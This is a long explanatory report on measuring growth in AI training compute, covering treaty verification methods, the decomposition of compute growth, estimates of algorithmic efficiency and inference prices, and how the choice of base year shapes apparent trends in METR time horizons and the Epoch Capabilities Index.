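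Once verifiers have found a data centre, they still need to work out how its owner used it. One method is compute accounting, in which a verifier estimates everything the site could have done and subtracts the declared work. A site with 50,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation performs 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the verifier's estimate of utilisation is off by five percentage points, the total is off by 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the European threshold. Compute accounting can reveal that a large part of a site's work is undeclared, but at big sites it needs very precise measurements to rule out a single undeclared run just above the threshold.

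Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus mostly on monitoring known chips. They argue that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, finding hidden chips will become impractical first, because small facilities leave fewer traces and look more like ordinary buildings. They expect tracking newly made chips to remain workable, since a handful of companies control the key stages of production.

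### Six layers of verification

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues combine several. Their scheme, designed with rival states in mind, covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. It aims to confirm that developers produced their models as declared, confirm the test results, account for all the work in known data centres, and establish that there are no hidden ones. Failing at any one of these would leave a way around the rules, so they judge the scheme by its weakest part.

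They then describe six layers, each of which could in principle meet all four goals.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Clearest view of the work | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that states may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Can fit existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
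| Analog sensors | Power meters help estimate total compute, and trusted machines re-run samples | Can fit existing chips | Needs new sensors and trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers may reveal violations | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
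| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | One state can act alone | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong check. If three independent layers each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would detect it. But Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely" independent. Staff loyalty affects both whistleblowing and interviews, for instance, so they may fail together.

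The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. They found a plausible approach to every implementation problem they identified, which is encouraging but falls well short of a working system. Their report is a working paper that hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

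### Readiness

Ansari reaches a similar conclusion in a survey that rates 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature. He also found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to establish that developers had declared every relevant run.

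Experts disagree widely about how soon that could change. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for hardware checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Much depends on who might try to defeat the checks. Ansari distinguishes between companies, other well-resourced groups and states, and argues that verification hardware has to make tampering visible but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. International nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in the same way.

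Growth statistics need less verification than a treaty does. Much of their uncertainty comes from good-faith guesses about utilisation, running time and token counts. Two estimates from each developer, backed by the provider's records if the developer rents its chips, would replace most of those guesses with measurements. This would not require new chips or proofs, although the figures could still be deliberately falsified.

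### Cost and trade secrets

The projected costs are modest compared with the price of a frontier model, but most are targets or estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an increase in hardware costs of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Cankaya aims for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1. When training compute grows fourfold a year, an overhead of 10 per cent delays a developer by about 25 days. That delay is tolerable if every competitor faces it, but harder for a company to accept alone.

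Secrecy is the more serious objection. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware estimates for regulation partly because chip counts and running times reveal less than a model's design or the size of its training data. The stronger methods use hashes, isolated machines and proofs to keep the rest private. But attackers might exploit any added device, and between rival states even the location and capacity of a data centre can be sensitive. The UN board mentions data centres that the parties build and guard jointly as one way to handle the most sensitive work.

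Cankaya also objects that a verified total would reveal too little. Two runs of the same size can produce very different models, so he wants evidence detailed enough to identify every piece of work a chip performs. That detail matters for an agreement that bans certain uses of AI or requires approval before a model is deployed. It matters much less for measuring growth in compute, which depends on the total, and collecting it would worsen the concerns about secrecy.

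Better evidence on accuracy would help with all of these objections. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public computing centres begin sharing measurements from known workloads now, starting with those that help distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work. These centres could also hold blind trials in which they run jobs whose exact compute they know, and separate teams estimate it from provider records, power readings or re-run samples. The teams' errors would show which methods can estimate a model's training compute to within 30 per cent, the margin the Commission already expects of developers.

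## Separating efficiency per unit from total volume

Even an accurate compute total combines several changes, which may move in opposite directions. Better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given test score while a developer's total compute rises because it is training larger models. A single growth figure might describe the efficiency gain, the growth in total compute, or the product of the two.

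### Taking growth apart with logarithms

The hardware formula multiplies four quantities to get training compute. Their growth factors therefore multiply as well, which means that their logarithms add up:

log(growth in compute) = log(growth in chips) + log(growth in speed) + log(growth in time) + log(growth in utilisation)

Dividing each logarithm on the right by the one on the left gives that factor's share of the growth. Suppose a developer trains one large model a year:

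| | Year one | Year two | Growth factor | log₁₀ | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 | 0.398 | 52% |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 0.301 | 39% |
| Training time | 90 days | 120 days | 1.33 | 0.125 | 16% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% | 0.875 | −0.058 | −8% |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **3.1 × 10²⁵** | **1.8 × 10²⁶** | **5.8** | **0.766** | **100%** |

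The rounded shares add up to 99. Utilisation has a negative share because it fell. If it had stayed at 40 per cent, compute would have grown 6.7-fold.

With ordinary subtraction, the contribution of each change depends on the order in which the changes are counted. If the extra 15,000 chips are counted first, they add 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 31 per cent of the increase. If they are counted after the other three changes, they add 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 72 per cent. With logarithms, their share is 52 per cent in any order.

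Now suppose the developer's methods also improved, so that in year two it could match the year-one model with a third of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency has then tripled. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by that gain, has grown about 17.5-fold (5.8 × 3). Better methods account for 38 per cent of this growth and physical compute for 62 per cent.

### Which number to headline

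The developer could truthfully lead its report with any of these figures:

| Headline | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| Our chip count grew 2.5-fold | The expansion was moderate |
| Our cluster's peak speed grew 5-fold | The developer computed five times as much, though peak speed leaves out time and utilisation |
| Our training compute grew 5.8-fold | The model improved only because the run was larger |
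| Our effective compute grew 17.5-fold | The developer used 17.5 times the resources, or its model is 17.5 times as capable |
| We need 67 per cent less compute for the same result | AI is using fewer resources |
| Our utilisation fell from 40 to 35 per cent | The developer is becoming less efficient |

Most of these conclusions are wrong. Energy use depends on the chips and how long they run, so the 67 per cent saving doesn't show whether the electricity bill fell. Utilisation can drop even when algorithmic efficiency rises a lot, because it measures how busy the chips are, not how much the model learns from each operation. A regulator applying a threshold in FLOP needs the 5.8-fold figure, while someone trying to anticipate capability also needs the threefold one.

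### Growth in training compute since 2018

Epoch AI has done the same decomposition for real models. It selected models from its database of notable models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It dropped models from before 2018 and those fine-tuned from a base model, which left 63. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor against release date, and repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

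| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74× to 4.62× |

More chips account for about 40 per cent of the combined growth in the three factors, longer training for 33 per cent and faster chips for 27 per cent. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6-fold growth a year, not the 4.2-fold measured directly, because each row is missing data for different models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product of those figures grew 4.3-fold a year, which isn't significantly different from the direct measurement.

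Where a developer hadn't disclosed its number format, Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic on chips designed to speed it up. The growth in chip speed therefore includes gains from switching to shorter formats as well as from better chips. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main results because only 22 models had an estimate. Among those, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for roughly 7 per cent of the growth in training compute.

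The results changed little when Epoch AI used the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, although the share from more chips rose to 48 per cent with the top 5. Starting in 2017 or 2019 also made little difference, except that chip speed grew faster (1.6-fold a year) with the 2017 start. Chip speed rises in steps as new generations arrive, but a stepped fit gave about the same annual growth as the smooth one.

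A separate dataset supports the hardware figures. Epoch AI finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which is close to the 2.4-fold we get by multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in speed per chip.

The decomposition also helps forecasters anticipate slowdowns that the total alone would not reveal, because the three factors face different limits. If training time kept growing 1.53-fold a year, a run length of 100 days would grow to about a year in three years. Developers are unlikely to wait that long for a model when chips and methods are improving so quickly. If training time stopped growing and the other trends continued, compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

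### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Chip counts and running times are recorded somewhere, but algorithmic efficiency has to be inferred by comparing models, most directly by retraining old and new ones. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, measuring how much compute 15 models needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. They hoped that reporting such gains would become normal practice.

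Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the share of progress credited to better methods, rather than more compute, depends on the performance target. Older methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so the efficiency gain looks small. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, in which case better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

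Retraining large language models would cost too much, so researchers work from the compute, test scores and release dates of existing models. For example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula relating the three across hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

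Ho and colleagues used the capability scores behind the ECI in their 2025 paper. Their formula is

C = k × log F + b

In the equation C = k log F + b, C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained for each unit increase in log F, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. A comparison of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

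The estimate is very sensitive to k. If more compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 models have a slope of 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a slope of 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. Including statistical error, the range across the three Llama generations runs from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

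The other approach uses no formula. The researcher picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and draws a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this approach to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year, and an average with subjective weights for each capability level gives about 60-fold. The post forecasts a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

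These lines often rest on only a few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while MIRI's covers a later period and includes post-training. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A developer can distil an existing model into one that needs much less compute, but distillation alone doesn't produce a model more capable than any before it.

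The counting rule also affects measured efficiency. Suppose an older model took 20 units of compute to train from scratch, and a new one matches it with 5 units by learning from a teacher that took 15. Efficiency appears to improve fourfold if only the new model's training is counted, but including the teacher brings the total back to 20 units and removes the gain. A developer that leaves the teacher out of its reported compute, and then adds an efficiency gain measured the same way, may be crediting better methods for what the teacher's compute contributed.

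Better data may explain more of the gain in training efficiency than better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain a year would mean that DeepSeek's methods were about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Developers have also replaced raw web text with heavily filtered and synthetic data aimed at the skills they want, but Epoch AI isn't sure that this explains the rest. Its best guess is a tenfold gain a year across all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

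Industry averages also hide large differences between models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It explains each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by the model's compute, release period and developer. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. This is roughly 3.5-fold a year. Even with developer and period accounted for, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A developer that applies an industry average to its own model could therefore misjudge the model's efficiency by far more than a year's progress.

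Mertens and colleagues also report that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. Over a similar period, the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

That second figure, the 5,000-fold rise in compute, looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, so a 5,000-fold rise would put GPT-4.5 at 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, the rise was at most about 600-fold. That is still far larger than the 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency, so the finding that compute drove most progress at the frontier probably holds.

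### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

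The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so the switch saved more as the runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

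| Source of the gain | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| **Total** | **3,360-fold** |

The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a total gain of 22,000-fold over the same period. The two annual rates are 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold. For a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

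The choice of reference model matters even more. If a series of sparse Transformers is trained with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while its efficiency relative to a standard Transformer stays constant at a factor of two. A developer could therefore report rising efficiency without inventing anything, just by training larger models and comparing them with an old design.

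The largest experimental models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning. Earlier statistical evidence conflicts with this extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the benefit of scaling had changed over time, found almost no change and left this effect out of its main formula, though Epoch AI doubts that existing datasets are good enough to detect it.

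Newer evidence suggests that progress also varies by skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. The relationship fitted on older models stayed accurate for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising. An efficiency figure based on mathematics would therefore overstate progress on the stable benchmarks. The measure covers only pre-training compute, so the rise in mathematics could partly reflect more post-training, not just better methods.

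### What this does to effective compute

An effective-compute figure is subject to all of this uncertainty. The table applies different efficiency gains to the invented developer and to the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured.

| Efficiency gain in a year | Effective compute, invented developer | Share of its growth due to efficiency | Effective compute, real trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12× | 28% | 8× |
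| 3× | 17.5× | 38% | 13× |
| 6× | 35× | 50% | 25× |
| 10× | 58× | 57% | 42× |
| 60× | 350× | 70% | 250× |

The developer's chips and running time are the same in every row. With a threefold gain, most of the growth comes from physical compute, and with a tenfold gain, most of it comes from better methods. The error also compounds, so after three years, estimates based on threefold and sixfold annual gains differ by a factor of eight. This is a serious problem for any company that sets a safety threshold in effective compute.

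Combined figures are common nonetheless. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms into one growth rate of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the parts separate, with training compute growing about fivefold a year and efficiency improving two- to sixfold, which multiply to between tenfold and thirtyfold a year. A reader who sees only "tenfold" can't tell whether it means five times the compute and twice the efficiency, or the reverse. Chip controls would affect most of the growth in the first case and much less in the second.

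Uncertainty about efficiency also affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. This happens in 49 per cent of the simulations. It never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. No other input affects the result as much. This is a good reason to measure efficiency better and to avoid including a rough estimate of it in a compute figure.

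### Prices per token and per task

The same problem arises with the cost of using AI models. Total spending is the price per token multiplied by the tokens used per task and the number of tasks. Suppose the price falls by 60 per cent, from $10 to $4 per million tokens, but a model that reasons for longer uses 20,000 tokens per task instead of 5,000. The cost per task then rises by 60 per cent, from 5 cents to 8. If the number of tasks also rises from one million to three million, total spending grows from $50,000 to $240,000, which is 4.8 times as high.

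Actual prices show a similar split. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens they used by their prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. The cost of running the top-scoring models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

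They also tried to isolate algorithmic efficiency in running models by looking at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep profit margins low. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year, or roughly 3.2-fold after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But this again covers only models with the best performance for their price. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which would mean efficiency fell slightly, though the interval also includes a gain.

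*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of the cheapest models at each capability level. The average list price per token rose slightly from January 2025 to July 2026. After adjustment for capability, it fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval of about 10 to 59 per cent), because new models offered more capability at similar prices.

Zhu's three series for the price of a completed task disagree on the direction of change, and all their intervals include zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a decline, but Zhu has withdrawn that finding. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu also cites a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman that estimates a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given performance, but Zhu's data cover too few of the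 same models to test that estimate.

The price index also depends on the capability scale. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall in price became much smaller under two of the three statistical treatments. An efficiency estimate built on a capability index has the same weakness because it depends on the distances between models' scores as well as their order.

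Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. It also reports that, across the industry, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of chip capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

### The figures a reader needs

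To let a reader rebuild the growth in training compute, a developer would have to publish at least these figures for both years:

- the number of chips of each type, and their peak speed in the number format used
- the running time
- the measured utilisation
- the resulting training compute, with the counting rule

A report should state any efficiency claim separately from total volume, and give the reference model, the test and target score, the amount of compute at which the developer measured the gain, and an error range. For the cost of running models, it should give at least the price per token, the number of tokens per task at a stated score, and the number of tasks.

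A developer that wants to keep its cluster size secret could publish only the growth factors. In the invented case, a reader can multiply 2.5, 2, 1.33 and 0.875 to get 5.8 without learning how many chips the developer has. This is enough to check a growth claim, but a regulator with a threshold in FLOP would still need the absolute figures.

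## How the choice of base year changes apparent growth

A growth factor also depends on the period it covers. Two analysts can count compute in the same way, use accurate figures for the same models and still publish very different growth rates, because one starts in 2012 and the other in 2018. The same happens with time horizons and capability indices.

### Training compute from different starting points

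The best-known growth figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth. It divided the history into three eras. Compute grew slowly until about 2010, then much faster once researchers took up deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. The third era began in late 2015, when large companies started training a separate group of models with far more compute than the rest.

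Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with about three times as many estimates. The table shows how much apparent growth depends on the period and on which models are included.

| Analysis and models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, selected large results | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
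| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, ten largest at any time | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |

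Epoch AI recommended summarising growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year. Its current estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is about fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

### Why the 2018 figure was so steep

OpenAI's series began with very little training compute. Its first system, the image-recognition model AlexNet, trained for five to six days on two gaming chips, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the 2018 analysis, most results before 2014 used one to eight chips because few researchers had the software to train on more. Researchers then developed ways to use hundreds of chips at once and found employers willing to pay for them.

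Much of the growth was therefore catching up with hardware that already existed. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth later slowed because runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took time to build. Training compute for notable language models followed a similar path, growing 9.5-fold a year from 2017. For the largest of them, growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they had caught up with the biggest AI models of other kinds in 2020.

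The last model in the series, AlphaGo Zero, also affected apparent growth. Most of its compute went to simulating games of Go, so it is an unusual model to compare with an image classifier. Epoch AI left it and a related system, AlphaGo Master, out of its preferred estimate. Including them makes frontier growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards (3.3-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold).

Sevilla and colleagues tested how the choice of dates affected the growth rate in their own data. From AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. With the same start date but an end date of February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months, and annual growth fell from about 9.5-fold to 4.3-fold.

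The years after AlphaZero also show faster growth than the full period, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Both parts can be faster than the whole because Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to each, and the lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop that neither growth rate includes. An analyst who splits a trend this way can report rapid growth in every period and so overstate growth overall.

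Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. Growth might have slowed after 2017, or OpenAI might have mixed two trends by fitting one line through ordinary models and the new, much larger ones. They preferred the second explanation but weren't confident about the boundary between the groups, which they first drew by eye.

OpenAI also revised its comparison between AI training compute and Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording, which gave a 3.5-month doubling time for AI and said that Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling time, would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The later wording gives 3.4 months for AI, two years for Moore's law and a sevenfold increase under Moore's law. The gap between the two grew mostly because OpenAI switched to a longer doubling time for Moore's law.

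### How the 2018 trend fared as a forecast

OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit growth in training compute, but that it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing so fast would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI had estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If chips had got no cheaper, a $5 million cluster growing tenfold a year would have reached that $1 trillion in a little over five years.

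Growth slowed almost immediately. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis showing that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. Extending the old trend to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives a model trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 1/5,000 of that.

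Epoch AI checked its estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The projection for March 2023 is 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits GPT-4. The projection for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, is 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for that model.

This test is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI had fitted the rate to data that included those models. When Epoch AI used only models released before GPT-3, it found annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates would put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true value was probably in that range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

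### Time horizons

The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is higher when the trend starts later. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and published growth rates for both.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
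| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 197 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

METR didn't retest any model from before 2023, so the revised trend from 2019 uses old results for its earliest models. Over two years, horizons would grow 13-fold, 48-fold or 300-fold, depending on which of the three revised rates continued. A forecaster who quotes "METR's doubling time" without a start date could mean any of the three rates.

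The higher rates are also less certain. METR's range for the doubling time in its revised trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8- to 10.7-fold a year. It published no range for the trend since 2024, which is based on fewer models.

The apparent acceleration is recent. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), compared the trend since 2019 with a trend since 2023 that left out the shortest tasks, and the two growth rates were within 11 per cent of each other. Ten months later, the rate since 2023 was 50 per cent higher than the rate since 2019 on the revised tasks, but only 18 per cent higher on the original ones. The change is due partly to newer models and otherwise to the different choice of tasks.

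### When the old figures change

When METR revised its tasks, its time-horizon estimates changed even for models that had not. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Growth between the two models was therefore 26-fold on the original tasks, or a doubling every 187 days, and 61-fold on the revised tasks, or a doubling every 148 days.

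METR thinks the revised set is better, partly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. METR has human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others.

In March 2026 METR changed past values again, this time to correct an error. Its curve-fitting method penalised steep curves, which made every curve shallower than the data justified. The penalty tended to lower the 50 per cent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones (METR, 2026), so it exaggerated growth. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less.

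Such a correction matters more when the baseline is short. A 20 per cent cut removes about a third of one doubling. The revised trend since 2024 covers nearly eight doublings, so if the cut applied only to its last model, the doubling time calculated from the first and last models would lengthen from 89 days to 92. For two models six months apart, the same cut to the later model would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to 105.

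Estimates for the newest models are often the least certain. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 12 hours, but it drops to about seven when METR excludes publicly available tasks. METR found no sign that Anthropic had trained on those tasks, and suspects that a handful of them have too much influence on the estimate. Most of the other reasonable methods METR tried also lowered the estimates for recent models, though usually by less than the published margin of error.

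METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes these changes fairly easy to follow because it shows the results from both sets of tasks and has a dated list of updates, including the March correction.

### Three baselines for the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an ECI score of 167. The table shows the growth to that score from each of three earlier OpenAI models.

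| Base model | Release | ECI score | Points gained by September 2026 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 41.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 38.2 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 17.0 | 15.8 |

A company could show steady progress by measuring from each of the two later models, which both give about 16 points a year, or show acceleration by comparing the 15.8 points a year measured from GPT-5 with the 11.9 measured from GPT-4. The rate from GPT-4 is lower mainly because the top score rose only about 1.5 points in the first 14 months, before GPT-4o came out.

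Moving the starting point by a few days can also change apparent growth. Epoch AI dates Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24 May 2024, 11 days after GPT-4o, and scores it at 132.3. Starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o lowers the growth rate from 16.5 to 15.2 points a year.

Differences between editions of the index add a smaller error. GPT-4o scores 128.3 in the December 2025 edition, half a point below the figure in the table, which changes its growth rate by about 0.2 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in that edition and 142.7 in a later one. These differences are small over two years, but half a point would matter when comparing two models released a few months apart.

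The margin of error on the base model's score matters more. GPT-4's 90 per cent range runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so growth from GPT-4 to Astra could be between 10 and 15 points a year, even if Astra's score were exact. GPT-5 appears to be a more precise starting point because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150 to set the scale.

### Endpoints and fitted lines

Each index rate in the table compares just two models. A fitted line uses every model in the series, so it depends less on the first and last ones.

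Epoch AI's data from December 2021 to December 2025 include 17 models that set a new record when they came out, from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro. The gain between those two models averages 12.7 points a year, but a straight line fitted to all 17 rises by 10.9 points a year. If an analyst drops Gopher and starts with the next record, set five days later, the rate between the first and last models falls to 11.4, while the fitted rate falls only to 10.5.

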